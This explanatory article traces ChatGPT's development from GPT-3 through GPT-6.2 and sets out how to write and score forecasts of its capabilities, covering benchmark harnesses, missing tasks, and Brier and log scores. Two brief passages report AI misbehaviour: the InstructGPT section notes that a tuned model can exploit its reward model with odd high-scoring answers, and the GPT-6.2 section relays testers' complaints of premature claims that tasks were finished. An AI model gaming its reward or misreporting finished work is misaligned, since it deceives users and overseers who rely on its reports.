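# What ChatGPT and its successors may be able to do next, and how to forecast it

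## From GPT-3 to ChatGPT and its successors

ChatGPT is a conversational program that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. OpenAI has changed the model inside ChatGPT many times since the launch. The improvements came sometimes from a bigger network, sometimes from a new way of training it, and sometimes from software that let it open a web page or move a mouse. Forecasts of what ChatGPT will do in six or eighteen months have to treat these sources separately, because they may improve at different rates and outsiders can see some of them far better than others.

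### GPT-3 and next-token prediction

In 2020, Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. Its predecessor, GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion.

The training task was simple to state. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then nudges the parameters so as to lower the penalty

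$$-\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{tokens so far})$$

If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39 (with natural logarithms); at 0.5 it falls to 0.69. GPT-3 was trained this way on about 300 billion tokens. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a pretrained or base model. The network picks up grammar, the capital of Peru and the usual structure of a legal contract without being explicitly taught them, to the extent that they help it predict the next token.

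GPT-3 surprised people with its ability to take on a task from the prompt alone. If a prompt lists three English words with their French equivalents and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is the French for the fourth. The examples change which text is likely to come next without changing the model's parameters. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA with no examples in the prompt and 71.2% with several. Its skills were uneven, though. With examples in the prompt, it added two-digit numbers almost without error but got only about one in ten five-digit sums right.

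GPT-3 was also awkward to use. A base model continues text, and on the internet one question often follows another. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced more requests of the same sort, so the user got no explanation even if the model could have given one.

### Learning from human feedback

Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT. They kept GPT-3's architecture and trained the model further in three stages.

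A team of about 40 contractors first wrote good responses to prompts, many of which came from customers of OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model). The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses, using roughly 13,000 prompts.

Writing good answers is slow, and judging them is quicker. So in the second stage the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt, from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs in which one answer beat another. From such pairs the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number *r(x, y)*. They fitted it so that

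$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Raters are expected to split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and to prefer an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other about 88% of the time.

The third stage was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards answers with higher scores. The quantity to maximise was, in its main part,

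$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{imitation}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the two πs are the probabilities that the new model and the model from the first stage give to the answer. The second term is a leash. The reward model is only an imitation of the raters, and without some penalty for drifting away the language model can find odd answers that score well and that no person would like. The tuned models also lost ground on some standard language tests, and the researchers recovered much of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text back in.

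Raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. According to the InstructGPT paper, reinforcement learning on the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

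This result is awkward for forecasters. Someone in 2020 who expected usefulness to follow the size of the network would have had a sensible theory but missed what happened next, when usefulness rose a great deal while the network stayed the same size or shrank. However, the raters judged answers to the kind of prompt that OpenAI's customers sent, much of it writing and brainstorming, and their preference doesn't mean the small model knew more facts than the large one. Human feedback largely brought out abilities the model had already gained in pretraining. Such improvements are hard to foresee because a base model can be capable of more than anyone has yet got it to do. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and outsiders usually learn little about how much of it a company has done.

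### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first tools

OpenAI made ChatGPT by training a GPT-3.5 model in much the same way as InstructGPT, but on dialogues in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. It had finished training the GPT-3.5 model itself early in 2022, several months before the public noticed the model. The changes in between were the tuning and a free web page with a text box.

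GPT-4 followed in March 2023. It was broadly more capable and accepted images as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did not give the model's parameter count, the amount of computation used in training or a description of the data. Scale presumably accounted for much of the improvement, but from then on outsiders could no longer look up the size of OpenAI's leading model and reason from it.

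In the same month, OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to tools, including a web browser, a program that ran Python code, and other companies' services. Tools give a model things that pretraining can't, such as today's news or the exact product of two long numbers. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result as text for the model to read. The harness also provides the tools, selects what stays in the model's context during long tasks, and moves the work from one step to the next.

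People use the term "agent" for a model and harness that repeatedly check the current state, choose an action and observe the result, working toward a user's goal with little supervision.

### Reasoning trained on checkable answers

The next source of capability was training models to reason, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with o1, the first model in its o-series. Before it answers, o1 writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning, in which it can try an approach, detect an error and start again. Earlier models would also reason step by step if a user asked, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 reason well.

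OpenAI said little about the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar one in *DeepSeek-R1*, which shows how such training can work. DeepSeek's researchers gave a base model mathematics and programming problems. A simple rule compared each final mathematics answer with the known one, and a program ran tests on the code. The model earned reward for correct answers and for keeping to a set format. This part of the training used no human rankings, and the version called R1-Zero was also given no example answers. During training, R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of reasoning grew longer without anyone asking for that.

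This kind of checker is harder to exploit than a reward model and costs almost nothing to run, so a company can train against it for much longer. But such checkers exist only for some tasks. Progress should be faster where a machine can verify the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, than in tasks like writing a good letter of condolence. Forecasters should therefore ask how each skill could be graded during training.

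The o-series brought a second change, in how much computation a model uses while answering, known as test-time compute. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 did better the longer it reasoned. On the same AIME problems, the same network solved 74% with one attempt each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scorer picked among 1,000 attempts. A reported score of 80% is therefore incomplete without the amount of test-time compute used. Buyers can now set that amount themselves. OpenAI's developer documentation lists five levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6.1 Sol, from low to max.

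In 2025, OpenAI released systems that combined earlier lines of work. Operator, released in January, was an agent that received screenshots and returned clicks and keystrokes, so it could use websites made for people. This ability, called computer use, matters because most office software has no special interface for a language model. In April, OpenAI released o3, which could search the web, run code and examine images while reasoning.

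### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

GPT-5 put the fast models and the reasoning models under one name. According to 9to5Mac, it replaced GPT-4o and several reasoning models as the default. A router determined whether each request was answered at once or after reasoning. Releases came quickly after that, and the main ones are listed below. The dates from July to October 2026 come from OpenAI's list of releases, and those for November come from Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026).

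| Date | Release | What OpenAI offered as new |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Automatic choice between quick answers and longer reasoning |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Warmer, more natural answers |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Faster professional work |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | More from each token and each dollar |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | A new top model; computer use, coding, science |
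| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Cheaper members of the same family |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Near-Astra ability at a fifth of Astra's token prices |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 across ChatGPT | Faster answers with visual and interactive elements |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Fast computer use at scale |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Better professional work with fewer tokens, at lower cost |
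| 23 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol in the Chat tab | A version tuned for everyday conversation |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model's gains to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as its users and developers intend), without specifying how much each contributed. It also mentions training aimed at professional environments. Some of the gain came from outside the network. OpenAI reports that Astra with a faster Codex harness finished a test of web tasks 1.9 times as quickly as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol set-up, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the new model.

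GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman calls a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), improved on GPT-5.6 Sol much more in some areas than in others. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scores 41.4% against Sol's 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, but 60.3% against 59.9% on LifeSciBench, a life-science test. A new major version number is therefore weak evidence of how much any particular skill has improved.

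The cheaper models deserve more attention than they usually get. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that the company trained these two with methods similar to Astra's. A week later came GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI describes as close to Astra, 26 days after Astra itself. Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a fifth of that is $2 and $10. If the description is fair, and it is the seller's, then what only the most expensive model could do in early September was within reach of far more users before the month was out. (There was no public GPT-6.1 Astra; release decisions are a separate matter from capability.)

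OpenAI again emphasized efficiency with GPT-6.2. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work, and says both produce better results with fewer output tokens. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports impressive benchmark results, but also complaints from early testers about unproductive loops, premature claims that tasks were finished, and confusing replies. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, which may be true.

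Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the closest rivals to OpenAI's models. xAI has Grok, and DeepSeek and other companies publish models that anyone can download and run. The companies borrow techniques from one another, and which one leads changes over time. In OpenAI's own launch table, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, when both may use tools. A technique that works at one company is a reasonable guide to what another will ship some months later.

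### The model and the product

The claim "ChatGPT can do this" is ambiguous, because in late 2026 subscribers can use OpenAI's models in at least three places: the Chat tab for ordinary conversation, Work for handing over whole tasks, and Codex for software. Developers use the models through the API and supply their own harness.

The model behind one name can differ between Chat, Work, Codex and the API. In a post about GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said that it had tuned a version for everyday chats and would offer it only in Chat. According to a footnote on the Astra launch page, the GPT-5.6 Sol scores there come from the other version, which is used in Work, Codex and the API. The version of GPT-6.2 Sol that reached Chat on 23 November also had its own tuning, and Exame notes that Work and Codex kept theirs.

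The software around a model also affects what it can do. According to the August entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), Work became able to act on some websites after the user has signed in, and to start a scheduled task when an email or Slack message arrives. These abilities let a model complete a booking that it could only explain how to make in a plain text box. With Astra, Codex got an experimental feature that keeps notes when a long job outgrows the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and lets the model search the earlier material. Previously, Codex condensed everything into a summary, and each summary could lose the reason an earlier fix had failed.

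Access also differs by plan. In September, according to Notebookcheck, the Plus plan included Astra only in Work and Codex. Using Astra in the chat window required the Pro plan, which started at $100 a month, and OpenAI capped it at 50 messages a week on Pro's cheaper tier.

OpenAI warns on the Astra page that it runs its tests in a research environment or through the API, and that ChatGPT may answer somewhat differently because it has different standing instructions and tools. On that page, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Exame reports that the Chat version of GPT-6.2 Sol scored 64.5% on an internal variant of BrowseComp, at the highest reasoning level tested. The two scores can't be compared directly because both the models and the editions of the test differ. Still, someone who knew only Astra's score could easily expect too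 much of an ordinary chat.

A product can also lose capabilities. On 23 December 2026 OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT, as it generally retires models two generations back to free computing power for newer ones. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes one user who says it is the only model fit for cybersecurity research and another who considers it the last great one for writing. These social media complaints are anecdotal, but they are a reminder that a newer model can be worse for some users' purposes. GPT-6.2 Sol replaces it as the default and was still OpenAI's newest model on 26 November, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026).

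## Writing a forecast that can be scored

Many predictions about the next ChatGPT are too vague to be proved wrong. If someone predicts that a model will "master unfamiliar games" by the end of the year, two people can watch the same model and still disagree about whether it did. Forecasters avoid this by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event happened, before anyone knows the outcome. These rules are easy to leave incomplete, and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), shows how much can depend on one missing phrase.

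### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The score measures efficiency as well as success. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scores each level by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the model takes and squaring the result. If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, it earns 25% for that level. A score of 60% doesn't mean that a model finished 60% of the games.

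On 3 September 2026, the day GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A forecast of "over 90% by the end of 2026" had already come true with the second harness, but not yet with the first.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model. In it, the model writes visible notes as it plays and chooses which to carry forward. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, this harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

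OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. (OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.)

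OpenAI argues that ChatGPT and Codex use these settings, so a test without them understates what customers get. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness a like-for-like comparison because every model plays under the same conditions, whatever memory software its developer sells. It also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence, able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should manage under those conditions. Both positions seem reasonable. A forecast about what a Codex subscriber can do should specify the Provider Adapter, and one about progress between companies or generations should specify the Standard harness.

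Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison. When both models used the same harness, the jump was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

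ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
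| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Reasoning effort hardly changes Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness, whether Astra scores above 50% depends on it. More reasoning didn't always raise the score there, since Astra did better with none than with a little.

Leaving the harness open is also a choice, and it makes the forecast easier to meet. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, which had 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The developers let the model search a log of its moves and write scripts to analyse the game, and it wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. The developers reported the result themselves, and people playing in ARC Prize's tests had no such tools. Still, a forecast that allows "any model, any harness" could resolve because of someone's software, without a new model.

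### A comparison with nine tasks missing

Agents' Last Exam tests agents on long professional tasks, such as laying out a circuit board or computing legal fees from a billing register. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers an edition with 122 public tasks, lists GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, with a pass rate of 42.6% and a score of 73.1%. The pass rate counts only tasks the agent completed in full, while the score gives partial credit. An archived page, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, covers an earlier edition with 147 public tasks, on which the same model in the same harness has a pass rate of 34.2% and a score of 59.3%. Of these two editions, "Astra passes over 40% of Agents' Last Exam" is true only of the later one. The organisers plan to release new public tasks about every six months, so a forecast for next year that omits the version may refer to tasks nobody has seen.

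On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on this test, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figure for Astra came from the xhigh effort setting and covered all 122 tasks, while Fable ran at its maximum setting and its score covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model.

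Evaluators have no common rule for scoring fallbacks, in which another model answers in place of the one under test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how two firms scored the earlier Claude Fable 5, which sometimes fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers in Fable's score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

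OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra. If that gain starts from the leaderboard's 73.1%, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 78.3% and Fable about 72.8%. Full marks on the nine missing tasks would raise Fable to 74.8%, and zeros would lower it to 67.4%, so GPT-6.2 Astra would lead by between 3.5 and 10.9 points. The missing tasks therefore don't affect a forecast that OpenAI's model would lead, but they leave a forecast of a five-point lead unresolved. The cost claim is harder to judge, because Fable at a lower setting might have done nearly as well for much less money.

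### Systems, attempts, money and dates

Forecasters should name the product as well as the model in their criteria. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT on MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets. Forecasters should also state whether a model or setting that only its developer can use will count. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, and that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

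A forecast that a model "can" do a task is ambiguous unless it states how many attempts the model gets and how many must succeed. On SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI says Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. A stricter standard requires the model to succeed on every attempt. According to IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet and report benchmark correctly in all five attempts. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt would succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

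It's safer to write a dollar limit into the question, or to say that any cost is allowed, than to rely on someone else's rules. ARC Prize's written testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but ARC Prize published every Astra run in the table above, and each cost more than $17,000. If a question had required a result "under ARC Prize's official policy", forecasters could now argue either way about whether those runs count.

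The question should also set one deadline for the model's release and a later one for its result. The same policy gives ARC Prize up to 30 days after a model's public release to publish its score, so a model released on 20 December may have no official result until January.

Someone also has to decide whether the forecast came true. An outside evaluator is usually a better choice than the company selling the model, partly because companies revise their numbers. Fortune found, according to The Next Web, that five figures on OpenAI's launch page changed after publication. One was a rival's score on a mathematics test, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Outside evaluators make mistakes too. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, posted 66% for Astra's Standard score when the published table had 62.7%. The criteria should therefore name a page and the day on which to read it.

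With all this settled, the forecast about unfamiliar games becomes:

> Will ARC Prize's leaderboard on 31 January 2027 show a score above 90% on the Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-3 for a model that the public could use by 31 December 2026? The Semi-Private set is the unpublished games that ARC Prize uses for official scores. The score must be achieved with the Standard harness, at any reasoning effort and any cost.

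It's an ugly sentence, but a stranger could settle it in five minutes.

### Scoring the probability

A forecaster answers such a question with a probability, and a scoring rule then compares the probability with what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

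$$\text{log score} = \begin{cases} \ln p & \text{if it happened} \\ \ln(1-p) & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

This number is zero or negative, and closer to zero is better.

Two invented forecasters are asked in March 2026, the month ARC-AGI-3 launched, whether any model will score over 50% on the benchmark's Standard harness by the end of the year. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best model score at launch was 0.50%. The first forecaster says 10% and the second says 40%. Astra scored 62.7% in September, so the question resolved yes. The table shows the two forecasters' scores, the scores they would have received if no model had passed 50%, and the scores of a third person who answers 50% to every question.

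| Forecast | Brier, happened | Brier, did not | Log, happened | Log, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | -2.30 | -0.11 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | -0.92 | -0.51 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | -0.69 | -0.69 |

The second forecaster did better under both rules. But one question is weak evidence of skill, since events with a true chance of 10% happen one time in ten. If the first forecaster had given 10% to ten such questions and one had come true, the average Brier score would be 0.09, against 0.18 for someone who said 40% each time. The log scores differ by 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, because the second forecaster gave the outcome four times the probability. An observer who had thought the two equally likely to have the right probability should therefore now favour the second by four to one.

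Both rules reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*. The Brier score to expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

If a forecaster reports probability *p* but believes *q*, the slope of the expected Brier score with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest when they report exactly what they believe. The same is true of the log score. A cruder rule, such as one point for being on the right side of 50%, would give a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% no reason to report 10% rather than 45%.

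The Brier score and the log score treat forecasts near 0% or 100% differently. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of -4.61. A forecaster who gave it 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.998, which is hardly any worse, and a log score of -6.91. A forecaster who gave it 0% gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity. The log score suits cases where "this will never happen" is a much worse error than "this is very unlikely".

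Log scores and Brier scores are both in regular use. Metaculus' *Q4 AI Benchmarking* used log scoring to compare forecasting bots with professionals in late 2024. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with unusually good records) and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model in its sample. Comparing such averages across different sets of questions means little, because everyone scores better on easy questions.

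### Carlini's game

Overconfidence hurts most forecasters' scores more than lack of knowledge does. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) has players predict the performance of an existing model, which is easier than predicting that of a future one. Players see a question with its correct answer and enter the probability, from 0 to 1, that GPT-4 as it was at launch gets it right. The first question is about the capital of France. Later ones include finding the best move in tic-tac-toe and drawing the word "hello" with keyboard characters.

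At the end, Carlini tells players their log loss, which is the log score without its minus sign, and how well calibrated they were, meaning how closely their stated probabilities matched how often they were right. A player who leaves all 28 answers at 50% always gets a log loss of 0.69. On one copy of the results page, other players' average loss is above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions and averages about 1.40 across all 28.

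That doesn't show that the typical player did worse than a coin, because a few reckless answers can raise an average. The player on the same page was about 99.9% sure on thirteen questions and right on ten of them. Each of the three misses added a loss of 6.91, and together they made up 60% of the player's total. If the player had put 77% on each of those thirteen answers, matching how often they were right, the average loss would have fallen from 1.23 to 0.74 without any better knowledge of GPT-4. Carlini showed an average loss of about 0.85 to another player, who never lost more than 2.31 on a question.

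The questions may be harder to predict than everyday requests, because Carlini invites submissions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses. The players were also predicting the behavior of an existing model, which many of them could have used. A forecaster looking a year ahead has less evidence and should be more reluctant to write 99%.

### Checklist

Before giving a probability, write down:

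- the system, including the product, and whether unreleased models or settings count;
- the task set, its version, and what happens to missing tasks or fallback answers;
- the harness, tools and reasoning effort;
- the measure, the threshold and the number of attempts;
- the most that a run may cost;
- the last day for the model's release and the last day for its result;
- who decides, from which page, and what happens if the test changes;
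- the scoring rule.

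## How earlier forecasts of language models turned out

Enough forecasts about language models can now be checked to give forecasters a starting point. Between 2021 and 2023, almost everyone who made a numerical forecast underestimated progress. Since then, forecasters have often been closer on test scores but far off on revenue, and a few well-known forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses, and those that exist often use the same few tests.

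### Two tournaments

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted scores on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions across many academic and professional subjects, and GPT-3 had scored 44% on it. MATH has problems from contests for strong high-school students, and the best model had solved about 7% of them. Ajeya Cotra reviewed the outcome in 2023 in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. The forecasters expected 57% on MMLU by June 2022, and the best model reached 68%. On MATH they expected 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model reached 50%.

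Most of the MATH result comes from one paper, which introduced a model called Minerva and came out on 29 June 2022, a day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was still about 7%, so if the question had closed two days earlier, the forecast of 13% would have looked a little too high. That hardly excuses the forecasters, who had left almost no room for a jump. They had also predicted 52% by 2025, which even Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high, and the field nearly reached it three years early.

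His next forecasts were better. In mid-2022 he predicted a range of scores for July 2023 on each benchmark, and the actual scores fell near the middle, at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader tournament in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects from nuclear war to AI. The superforecasters didn't need to know much about neural networks to earn that name. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most had finished in the top 2% of a tournament run for the US intelligence agencies, and the others had done very well on a public site for geopolitical questions.

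By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. These are the probabilities the two groups had given to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
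| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Under the log score, the four outcomes together favour the experts by about 65 to 1. That ratio overstates the evidence, because all four outcomes resulted from progress in the same kind of model. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 (the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes, and the real figure was 0.01 million), so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and rare events that don't happen, which many of the questions concerned, but predicting no change would have been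 badly wrong on the AI questions. The group's median was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation.

### What AI researchers expected

Survey forecasts cover familiar tasks, which makes them easier to understand than benchmark forecasts but harder to grade. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 and again in mid-2022 when AI would reach a long list of milestones. Cotra found the 2016 answers reasonably well calibrated overall, though progress was slower than the researchers expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. For example, they expected AI to write a standard sorting program in Python around 2026, but it did so in 2021.

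The 2022 answers were less accurate. The researchers expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. Cotra judged that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. People could disagree about how good the essay has to be, but that would hardly explain an error of years.

Researchers' long-range forecasts have also changed a lot. Sarma and colleagues note that between two large surveys a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The technology advanced during that year, but such a large revision suggests that the earlier date was little more than a guess.

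The largest miss so far was in mathematics, if the result holds up. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the order of a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and may need several years to do so. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

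### GPT-4, item by item

Stephen McAleese published predictions for GPT-4 in February 2023, a month before its release, and later checked them. He first estimated how much computation OpenAI would use, then the model's average prediction error (its loss), and then the MMLU score that earlier models' results suggested for that loss.

| Item | McAleese's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Around the middle of 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
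| Training computation | 5.63 × 10²⁴ operations | About 2.2 × 10²⁵, by an outside estimate |
| Training time | 1 to 6 months | Probably 4 to 7 months |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Context window | 8,192 tokens | 8,192, with a second version at 32,768 |
| MMLU score | 79.4% | 86.4% |

McAleese calculated that his forecast of GPT-4's MMLU score was off by about 8%, dividing the gap by the true score, and called that fairly accurate. A commenter thought he should compare wrong answers instead. McAleese had expected GPT-4 to miss 20.6% of the questions, about 50% more than the 13.6% it missed. The commenter's measure is better near the top of a test, where each point is a larger share of what the model still gets wrong.

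McAleese attributed the misses to his simplifying assumptions, to how little outsiders knew compared with OpenAI, and to advances in algorithms, whose timing nobody can predict. His estimate of the computation was also about four times too low. A correct estimate would have implied a lower loss and therefore a higher MMLU score, so his method may have been sounder than his inputs. His figures can't settle this, because OpenAI never published a comparable loss and he inferred GPT-4's loss from its MMLU score.

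In December 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, predicted that GPT-4 would still make foolish mistakes and invent facts, and that it would not be a general intelligence. He was right on all counts, and OpenAI acknowledged the invented facts and reasoning errors in its technical report. But he gave no error rates, so his predictions would have been just as correct if GPT-4 had made a tenth as many mistakes. He therefore deserves credit for being right, but very little for foreseeing what the model could do.

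### The present state and the rate of change

In 2023 Steinhardt suggested that so many people were surprised because most of them make what he called a zeroth-order forecast, in which they look at the best current system and add an improvement that feels reasonable. In a first-order forecast, the forecaster measures how fast the field has been moving, carries that rate forward, and then allows for reasons it might change. If the best score on a test rose from 30% to 50% over the past year, a zeroth-order forecast for next year might be 55%, while a first-order forecast would start from 70%.

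The second habit is better, but it wouldn't have helped people forecasting MATH scores in 2021, because the published scores showed almost no progress to extrapolate. The benchmark's creators wrote that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that high scores would require better algorithms. Extrapolation also underestimates progress when the rate of progress increases. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued.

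(Steinhardt added that even a careful look at the present would have helped, since OpenAI was already offering a model very like ChatGPT's before the launch.)

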